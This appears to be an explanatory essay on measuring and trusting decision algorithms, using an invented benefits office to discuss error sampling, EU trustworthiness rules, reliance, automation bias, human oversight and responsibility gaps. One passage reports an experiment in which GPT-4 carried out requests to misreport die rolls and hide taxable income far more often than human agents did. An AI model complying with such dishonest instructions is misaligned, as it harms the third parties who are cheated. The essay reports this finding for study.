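The square root is the typical distance between the true rate and the rate in a sample of 200, so the formula gives an interval containing every true rate that would make the observed 4 percent unsurprising. Here the interval runs from about 2.0 to 7.7 percent. If the manager repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes the caseworkers' rate of 6 percent, so the test does not show that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes than they do. If she checked 1,000 decisions and found 40 wrong, the interval would run from about 3.0 to 5.4 percent, and she could be fairly confident that the algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

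She would still know little about the direction of the errors, because only about 40 of the first 200 decisions would be refusals. She could sample refusals separately. If 35 out of 200 were wrong, the interval for the error rate would run from about 13 to 23 percent. The caseworkers' refusals are wrong about 17.6 percent of the time (300 of 1,700), so a refusal is about as likely to be wrong whether the algorithm or a caseworker makes it. The algorithm wrongly refuses more people because it makes more refusals overall.

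It is even harder to show that the algorithm is worse for people who qualify. It wrongly refuses 4.2 percent of them, compared with 3.6 percent for the caseworkers. If the manager checked 1,000 people who qualify and found that the algorithm had refused 42, the interval would run from about 3.1 to 5.6 percent, which includes the caseworkers' rate. An office could test thoroughly and still not detect that the algorithm wrongly refuses 50 more people a year than the caseworkers would.

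A test that finds no errors in 300 decisions is evidence only that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. An office that decides 10,000 claims a year could therefore still get almost 100 of them wrong.

A random sample is most likely to miss rare errors, even serious ones. Suppose the algorithm makes a mistake that leads to an eviction once in 5,000 claims, or twice a year. A random sample of 300 claims would miss it about 94 percent of the time. The manager would do better to look for such mistakes deliberately, by testing the algorithm on difficult claims invented for the purpose.

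All of this assumes that the people who recheck a decision know the right answer. If they only compare it with the old decision on file, they are measuring agreement with caseworkers who were wrong 6 percent of the time, and a perfect algorithm would appear to have a 6 percent error rate.

### When conditions change

Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, cites a definition from the philosophy of technology in which reliability is the probability that something performs its function "under given conditions for a stated time interval". A sample of last year's claims is evidence about the system's reliability under that year's conditions, but the manager wants to know how reliable it will be next year.

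Suppose that next year a tenth of the claims come from delivery-app workers paid by the job, and that the algorithm gets 30 percent of these claims wrong because it was trained on few payslips like theirs. If it still gets 4 percent of the other claims wrong, its overall error rate rises to 6.6 percent. The manager could not have learned this from any sample of last year's claims, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the old rate. The caseworkers might also struggle with these payslips, so she would have to recheck some of their decisions too before concluding that they had become the better choice.

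A system's reliability can vary by place as well as over time. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because he also notes reports that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities, and a mismatch with local doctors doesn't show who was right. But it still shows that an office shouldn't accept another country's test results in place of its own.

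A change in the law, a new claim form or an update from the software company could have the same effect. Earlier test results are less reliable after any of these changes, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The manager can't judge from an error rate alone whether the algorithm is good enough. The European Commission's expert group proposed a much broader standard in 2019, with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Roughly, people must stay in control of the system, and it must work safely and withstand faults, protect personal data, let people find out how it reaches its results, treat different groups fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Somebody must also answer for what it does.

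*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act reduced trustworthiness to the acceptability of a system's risks. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks. High-risk systems could go on sale after an assessment against the Act's requirements, one of which was that any remaining risks be acceptable. In many cases the developer could do this assessment itself. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

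Laux and colleagues object mainly that acceptability is a value judgement, which the proposal left largely to technical experts. At the benefits office, for example, a developer might accept 350 wrongful refusals a year, while the people refused might not. Laux and colleagues also reject labelling a system trustworthy before anyone has used it. In their view, trustworthiness needs continuing checks, communication and accountability, and it concerns the institution that uses the system as well as the technology. Reliability changes with conditions, which supports their case for continuing checks.

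Laux and colleagues also doubt that the law would make people trust AI. Research on risk finds that people who trust an institution tend to accept the risks it manages, but it doesn't establish which attitude causes the other. They also examined nine empirical studies of trust in public institutions that use AI, and report that none had EU citizens as participants.

Giving the public more say would not settle what is acceptable. In one American study that Laux and colleagues review, people thought it worse for software to miss a future offender than to predict wrongly that someone would offend. Criminal law usually has the opposite priority, which is to avoid punishing the innocent.

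The EU law, enacted in 2024, still aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (Article 1, quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*). According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, the Act still bases its signs of trustworthiness, such as the CE marking on high-risk systems, on risk. Bareis complains that the EU's rules never define trust, which makes them slightly circular, as if AI were trustworthy because the EU had regulated it. A defender could answer that a safety mark on a toaster is useful without a theory of trust. That seems fair, but the mark only shows that the toaster passed certain checks. The manager also has to compare the algorithm with her caseworkers.

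### Coleman's rule

The sociologist James Coleman treats the decision to trust as a bet in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. In his main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephones Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday. A shipyard in Amsterdam won't release his ship until it receives 200,000 pounds, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least 20,000. Within minutes, the bank's Norwegian manager arranges the payment without a contract or a signature.

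Let *p* be the probability that the trusted party performs, *G* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they do not. Coleman's rule is to place trust if

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*

This rearranges the inequality *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L* from the betting account of trust. If the deal were worth 2,000 pounds to Hambros, *L*/*G* would be 100, and the bank would need to be more than 99 percent sure of repayment. Coleman observes that *p* is often the hardest of the three to know, which is why merchant banks put so much effort into gathering information.

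People also estimate *p* by asking someone else. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only their reputation for good judgement if they are wrong, from guarantors, who lose money. An auditor who certifies the algorithm is an adviser. If the software company promised to repay the office for every error, it would be a guarantor, and its confidence in the algorithm would be better evidence than the auditor's.

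Suppose, contrary to the ledger, that the office itself bore the full 3,000 euros for every error in either direction. The algorithm saves 35 euros on each claim, so *G* is 35. When it makes a mistake, the office loses 3,000 euros but keeps the 35, so *L* is 2,965. The ratio of *L* to *G* is about 85, so under the rule *p* must be above about 0.988. The algorithm's *p* is only 0.96, so it seems the office should not use it.

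The expected costs point the other way.

| Euros per claim | Algorithm | Caseworkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding the claim | 5 | 40 |
| Expected cost of errors | 0.04 × 3,000 = 120 | 0.06 × 3,000 = 180 |
| Total | 125 | 220 |

The algorithm is 95 euros cheaper per claim. The first calculation wrongly assumed that caseworkers never make mistakes. Coleman's examples make this an easy error, because a banker who refuses the loan keeps his 200,000 pounds. The trust game, the standard model of such decisions, also gives a fixed payoff to a player who withholds trust, as shown in the diagram on the cover of Raub's *Rational Models* (2017). The benefits office has no such safe option, because somebody has to decide the claims.

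The rule works if the office measures gains and losses against what the caseworkers would cost on average. A correct decision by the algorithm costs 5 euros instead of 220, a gain of 215. A wrong one costs 3,005 euros, a loss of 2,785. The ratio of loss to gain falls to about 13, so the algorithm needs a *p* of only about 0.928, which means it is worth using if it gets fewer than about 7.2 percent of claims wrong.

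The test of 200 decisions does not quite establish even that, because the interval for the failure rate extends to 7.7 percent, and at that rate the algorithm would cost 236 euros a claim. The manager would probably be right to choose the algorithm on this evidence, but checking a few hundred more decisions first would be sensible.

An average cost is also more useful to the office, which handles 10,000 claims a year, than to a claimant, who has only one.

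### Where calculation stops settling the matter

Luhmann's view that trust replaces calculation once the possible damage exceeds the advantage comes from the psychologist Morton Deutsch. eCampusOntario's *Trust Systems Pioneers* quotes Deutsch's definition, in which a person makes a trusting choice when she takes a path that could turn out well or badly, the result depends on another person's behaviour, and the harm from a bad result would be greater than the benefit from a good one.

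The shipowner's loan meets Deutsch's conditions, since Hambros could lose far more than it could gain. But the bank can still calculate whether to lend if it knows *p*. If the possible loss is a hundred times the gain, *p* just has to be very high for the loan to be worth making. So the size of the possible loss can't explain why trust replaces calculation.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call Deutsch's restriction of trust to cases where the possible loss exceeds the gain arbitrary. They argue that people also trust each other in everyday matters where they have little to lose, and that trust comes in degrees. They agree with Deutsch that a greater perceived risk calls for more trust.

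Luhmann's claim is more convincing as a claim about what a person can know and what losses she can bear. The manager can calculate as long as next year resembles last year. She can't put a probability on a change in the law that nobody has proposed, so when she signs a five-year contract, she relies partly on the company to handle problems neither side has foreseen. A claimant who could lose her home has a reason to reject the calculation even if she accepts every number in it.

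The economist Oliver Williamson would remove the word "trust" from such decisions. "Calculative trust is a contradiction in terms", he wrote, and he thought that calling a business risk an act of trust adds nothing to the analysis. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they think trust is more than that, because the probability has to be based on something. One of Coleman's examples is a schoolgirl who lets a boy she hardly knows walk her home through a wood, where he assaults her. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father whose daughter is about to take such a walk. He would ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than for the probability of an assault, because the answers would make a high or low probability reasonable.

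Why an algorithm fails also affects what to do about it. Suppose it gets 4 percent of claims wrong because it misreads faint scans. The office can buy a better scanner and expect fewer errors. If the company had instead skipped some tests to meet a deadline, the error rate might be the same today, but the manager would have reason to worry about the next update. The error rate alone doesn't distinguish a lack of competence from a lack of care. Only the people who make the software can lack care, so this part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's argument applies to the company.

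### Trust as reliance with little checking

In a more recent account, the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo proposed in 2010 that trust in digital settings is a property of a relationship such as reliance, much as speed is a property of a journey. On her account, trust reduces the effort that someone spends on reaching a goal through another party. It can therefore be measured by how little that person checks, without being reduced to a probability.

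*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) builds on this idea and on a formal version that Ferrario published with Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò in 2023. In the formal version, trust falls as monitoring increases and rises with the stakes, meaning the gain a person expects from relying on the other party after allowing for possible losses. The stakes therefore depend on how confident she is that the other party will perform. This fits the intuition that someone who lends a friend 3,000 euros without a written agreement shows more trust than someone who lends 30.

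Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob accepts the system's results when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong. But he also compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He gets the same results as his colleagues with much more effort, so on this account he trusts the system less than they do. His trust can grow if he checks less, or if he becomes more confident in the system while continuing the checks his hospital requires.

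Ferrario wants reliance to be efficient, but also based on what the system can actually do. This suggests that an office should check a great deal at first and check less as evidence accumulates. If a recheck costs 40 euros and catches any error, and each error costs 3,000, rechecking saves money when more than about 1.3 percent of decisions are wrong. The algorithm gets 17.5 percent of its refusals wrong, but only about 0.6 percent of its payments. If the office bore the cost of every error, it should therefore recheck all 2,000 refusals, for 80,000 euros a year, and stop rechecking every payment, which would cost 320,000 euros to prevent at most 150,000 in losses.

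Even if the error rate is low, the office should still check a small random sample of payments every month. If it stops checking altogether, it won't notice when the rate changes and its reason for stopping may no longer hold.

The account makes trust easier to study, because researchers can count checks more easily than they can observe goodwill. Ferrario admits that it still lacks a theory of how people form their estimates of success, and that nobody has tested the formal version systematically. It also has odd consequences. The simplest function with the right properties is the expected gain divided by the cost of monitoring. If a budget crisis made the manager cut her spending on checks from 8 euros a claim to 80 cents, and she expected the same gain, her trust in the algorithm would become ten times as great, although she had learned nothing new about it. Ferrario could reply that this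 trust would be badly founded, since the algorithm's capabilities did not cause it, but it seems more natural to say that she had taken a chance.

The claimant relies on the algorithm because she plans her rent around an expected payment, but she can't monitor it. For Ferrario, reliance always involves some trust, and if she is confident of being paid, the formal version of the account assigns her a very high level of it. The account doesn't distinguish between a person who chooses not to check and one who can't, and it leaves out what the office owes her if the payment never arrives.

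## Checking whether people rely on the system too much or too little

The manager has so far assumed in her calculations that a caseworker who rechecks a refusal will find any mistake in it. In practice, reviewers miss some mistakes and reverse some correct decisions. The value of a recheck depends on how often they do each, and an office can measure both.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

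Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it, requires people to tell right advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. By that standard, a caseworker who accepts everything from a very accurate system is only complying with it, not relying on it appropriately, because he would accept its mistakes too.

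Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its actual performance warrants. Which decisions a person rejects matters much more than how many, so matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is not enough. If an algorithm is right 96 percent of the time and a caseworker reverses a random 4 percent of its decisions, nearly all of his reversals will be mistakes. The share of correct decisions will fall from the 96 percent he would get by accepting everything to about 92.3 percent (0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04).

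In a common type of experiment, participants answer a question alone, see the system's answer and then give a final answer. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can count how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice and how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Experimenters usually have to plant some wrong advice to get enough cases. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), each participant did three tasks with a language model, and two of the model's three answers broke one of the task's constraints. Errors this frequent may make people warier than they would be with an office algorithm that makes few errors.

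The benefits office could run a similar test by slipping 200 old refusals, 35 of them wrong, into the ordinary work of three caseworkers. Suppose it got these results:

| Caseworker | Wrong refusals accepted (of 35) | Right refusals reversed (of 165) | Wrong decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Boris | 7 | 66 | 73 |
| Carla | 14 | 10 | 24 |

Anna signs whatever the algorithm produces. Carla is the only one of the three who reduces the number of wrong decisions. Boris reverses so many refusals that he more than doubles that number, although he also leaves the fewest eligible people without money.

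### Why a questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance

The office would not learn about these differences by asking the three caseworkers how much they trust the algorithm, though that would be easier. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See explained why in a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, which became the field's standard framework. They treated trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. People tend to misuse a machine when they trust it beyond its abilities, and to leave it unused when it would help if they trust it too little.

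Self-confidence also affects reliance. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite research in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A new caseworker and an experienced one could therefore report the same trust in an algorithm on a questionnaire but treat its refusals differently. Workload matters too. A caseworker with five minutes per file may sign refusals he distrusts because he has no time to find out what is wrong with them. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that features of a task can change people's reliance without changing their reported trust.

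Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, surveyed 1,602 people in Germany. Respondents with more trust in automated systems had a more favorable view of using them to distribute vaccines. This can help a government judge what the public will accept, but no respondent had to act on an algorithm's output, so the survey did not measure reliance. The experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counted how often participants used a system's predictions and separately asked how willing they were to rely on it, to test whether the two were related.

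*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that counting accepted answers can't separate someone who relies on a system for good reasons from someone who complies blindly. If Anna and Carla both accept a correct refusal, they get the same score, even if only Carla opened the payslips. The office could also log which documents each caseworker opened, which is close to Ferrario's idea of measuring trust by how little a person checks.

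Peters and Visser argue that relying on a system well takes some distrust as well as trust. More trust makes people readier to use a system, but to avoid its mistakes they must also be able to spot reasons not to rely on it. A training course that praised the algorithm might stop Boris from reversing so many correct refusals, but it would not help Anna find the incorrect refusals.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

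Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's output without checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a caseworker commits the first kind by signing a wrong refusal that the software recommended, and the second by overlooking an obviously forged payslip because the software raised no warning.

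Researchers first studied this in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed that work in 2010 and explained that people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduced automation bias.

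Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in 2015. In five studies, participants watched a statistical model, a human, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

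Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what they called algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. A standard measure of how much people use advice is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If someone first guesses that a man weighs 70 kilos, is told 80 and settles on 74, the weight is 0.4. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

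The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing its errors, whereas Logg's had usually seen none. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst's group later found that people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that the type of task and the level of automation help predict which tendency will dominate.

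The same caseworkers might rely on the algorithm too much in its first months and too little after a newspaper reports one terrible refusal, even though its error rate has not changed. The office should therefore repeat its test.

A reviewer can also rely too much on advice about some people and too little on advice about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands with predictions about teachers' performance, in experiments with 605 and 904 participants. When other evidence contradicted a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. But in the larger experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction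 came from an algorithm or an expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the same selective pattern. They suggested that officials had become more alert to bias after a recent childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The evidence that stereotypes affect who gets the benefit of the doubt therefore comes from members of the public, and it is unclear how long the officials' caution would last. An office can check for the problem by comparing how often its caseworkers reverse refusals for different groups of claimants, since an overall reversal rate would hide differences between groups.

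### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

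People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the reviewed experiments shows the pattern clearly because it used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for each task.

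| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. For example, people who can hardly tell a fake hotel review from a real one can't tell when to overrule the AI.

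In the benefits office, the algorithm is right 96 percent of the time and the caseworkers 94 percent, so giving caseworkers the last word on every claim would probably lower overall accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because results varied greatly between experiments and laboratory participants usually have the same information as the AI, while a caseworker can telephone the claimant.

The newer evidence on language models looks similar. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments on generative AI, read them and extracted the numbers. The October version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), but only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage,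 so some extraction errors may remain. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes time, many of these presumably tested models weaker than those in use in late 2026. As models overtake people at more tasks, human involvement should lower accuracy more often.

In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, takes this to mean that an explanation helps only if it gives the reader something to check. For example, a caseworker who reads "refused because the March payslip shows 2,140 euros" can open the payslip and find that the figure is 1,240, whereas "refused because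 income exceeds the limit" gives no figure or document to check.

*AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which seems to contradict this, but both results could be right. If advice is mostly correct, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise their average score, even if they get no better at noticing mistakes. *AutoAnalysis* also warns that such comparisons between experiments don't establish causes.

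People often don't check a system's answers even when they could. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people looked up consumer products with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those who used the language model tended to accept its first answer, even in hard tasks where it was often wrong.

Dividing the work between people and the algorithm looks more promising than having a person approve everything. In the 2026 data, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis included only three such experiments, too few to establish a gain. For the office, this would mean letting the algorithm decide routine claims and giving caseworkers the ones with missing papers or unusual work.

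### What people ask a machine to do

Delegating also changes what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

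| How participants made the reports | Honest participants |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose the data used to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the rates were very similar among the roughly half who did. Köbis and his colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to specify a lie.

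The last figure probably overstates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only full accuracy as honest, so people turning it at random would have seemed honest only about 14 percent of the time. But random choice can't explain the whole effect. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as it allowed, compared with the sixth expected from random choice. Even when people had to enter the false numbers themselves, a quarter cheated, which the researchers had not expected.

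It is less clear that people request more dishonesty from machines than from other people. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they requested about as much cheating from human agents as from machines. In a second game, they could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent.

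When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied 42 percent of the time in the die game and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In the tax game, humans complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 percent. The people who refused did so even though it lost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the machines' compliance with requests to cheat more than general reminders about honesty did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

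These experiments involved a few cents and did not take place in benefits offices, but something uncomfortably similar could happen in one. A manager who told her caseworkers to refuse people who qualify would have to write that down, and some of them would object. She could instead ask the software company to tune the algorithm for "lower expenditure" and never learn how it achieves that. Köbis and his colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. The office could follow this advice by requiring the manager to state, for every change of setting, how many more eligible people she expects the algorithm to refuse.

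### When a human reviewer catches errors

Many laws respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. This makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability.

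*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists three approaches that Green covers: restricting decisions that software makes alone, emphasising the reviewer's discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. An office could satisfy the first by having Anna sign every refusal. Discretion also has risks. Lumbroso describes a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion to depart from a risk score in racially patterned ways. They did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern became visible only when economists analysed many cases together.

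*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* provides the best evidence against Green's pessimism. It studies a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had probably noticed that the score didn't fit what the caller had told them. The case, which Green also discusses, shows that reviewers can catch errors when they have information of their own, but not that they usually will.

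Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be impossible, but they treat it largely as a problem of design. They say overseers must understand enough to see when to step in and have the power to do so. Other people should watch for patterns across many decisions, which someone handling one file at a time can't see. This is a reply to the claim that oversight is hopeless, but not to Green's complaint that governments adopt algorithms because of oversight nobody has tested. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain democratic approval, all before adopting it. The first two demands seem reasonable for any office that can run the test with the planted refusals. Democratic approval of every system would be slower, and voters may care little about wrongly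 refused claimants.

The results of such a test indicate where review is worth having. Let *w* be the share of the algorithm's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of right decisions that she reverses. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*h*/*f* > (1 − *w*)/*w*

For refusals, *w* is 17.5 percent, so a reviewer has to be at least 4.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. Carla's ratio is 9.9 and Boris's is only 2. If all reviewers worked like Carla, they would correct 210 of the 350 wrong refusals each year and return 630,000 euros to people who qualify. They would also approve 100 people who don't qualify, which would cost 300,000 euros, and the review itself would cost 80,000. If they all worked like Anna, the office would spend the same 80,000 euros and get only a signature and an employee to blame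 for wrong refusals.

For payments, the required ratio is 159, because only 50 of 8,000 are wrong. Even Carla, with the same habits, would stop about 480 correct payments to catch 30 wrong ones. This is another reason to review every refusal and only sample the payments. But the formula counts both kinds of error equally, so someone who thinks leaving an eligible family without rent is much worse than overpaying someone else might prefer Boris.

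Reviewers are more likely to catch errors if they decide before they see the algorithm's answer, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It takes as long as deciding the claim from scratch, so an office that introduced the algorithm to save time will be tempted to skip it. In its guidance on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2025) says it is wrong to assume that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. It also asks organisations to provide stable, healthy and fair working conditions. If the office expects each reviewer to handle 80 files a day and questions everyone who reverses more than a few, even Carla will soon work like Anna.

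## Establishing who answers for a wrong decision

A claimant at the invented benefits office earns 1,240 euros a month, but the algorithm reads her payslip as 2,140 and refuses her claim. Anna, the caseworker who accepts everything the algorithm produces, signs the refusal. The claimant loses 3,000 euros and wants to know who is responsible.

She might be asking what caused the refusal. The causes include the misread figure, Anna's signature, the manager's decision to buy the algorithm and perhaps a clerk who scanned the payslip on a faulty machine. Or she might be asking whom she can blame. People are usually to blame only if they knew, or should have known, what could happen and were able to prevent it, so the clerk probably isn't to blame if he couldn't have known about the fault. Somebody also owes her an explanation, even if nobody behaved badly. And somebody should pay her the 3,000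 euros, which the office could do right away without working out whose fault the mistake was.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that treats blame, explanation and compensation separately, because any of them can be missing when the others are present. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* distinguishes everyday praise and blame from the formal rules by which institutions reward or punish conduct. For example, Anna's colleagues might forgive her for signing even if the office's disciplinary rules punish her for it.

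### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its users can fully foresee or control what it does.
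3. So some of the harm that learning machines do is harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

Users of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so they take over control, and with it the blame, as long as the machine works as described. If it doesn't, the blame returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

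Matthias thinks learning breaks this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors.

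The loss of control is gradual. A programmer who writes every line can find a mistake and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the network keeps learning while people use it, those tests go out of date. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in this way. If the software company trains the benefits algorithm once and doesn't change it until the next update, the manager can still learn a good deal by testing it.

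The manager's knowledge is statistical, and Matthias says in a footnote that such knowledge doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. People blame a driver who speeds past a school every morning for the risk he takes, even though he can't say which child he will hit, or when. Similarly, the manager can't name the 350 people whom the algorithm will wrongly refuse next year, but if she has tested it properly, she knows roughly how many there will be.

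Another of Matthias's examples, a system for detecting lung cancer, supports the same conclusion. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very rare. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't to blame for a false alarm, because no system is perfect and this was the less dangerous kind of error. That sounds right, but it excuses the programmer because he made a good choice, not because he had no control. At the benefits office, the errors have shifted the other way, towards fewer wrong payments and more wrongful refusals, and somebody chose or at least accepted that balance.

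Matthias also assumes that society can't realistically give these machines up. That may be true of a program that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but the office could go back to its caseworkers for 40 euros a claim.

### Whether choosing to delegate is enough

The simplest reply to Matthias is that whoever decided to use the machine is responsible for the result. Danaher discusses a version of this argument by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Hospital managers who divide a budget between treatments are responsible for the result, and Di Nucci thinks they remain just as responsible if they have a machine divide it, because they have only chosen another way of making the same decision.

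Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the person in charge can be culpable if they knew the system was unpredictable. Examples are an officer who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission where it kills civilians, and a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

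The office manager therefore answers for adopting the algorithm. How far she is to blame for the misread payslip depends on facts that the word "delegation" leaves out. Perhaps the software company had discovered that faint scans cause misreadings and kept quiet. Perhaps it warned her, and she cancelled the rechecks anyway to save 80,000 euros. Or perhaps she tested the algorithm on faint scans, had every refusal rechecked by someone competent, and this was the first error of its kind.

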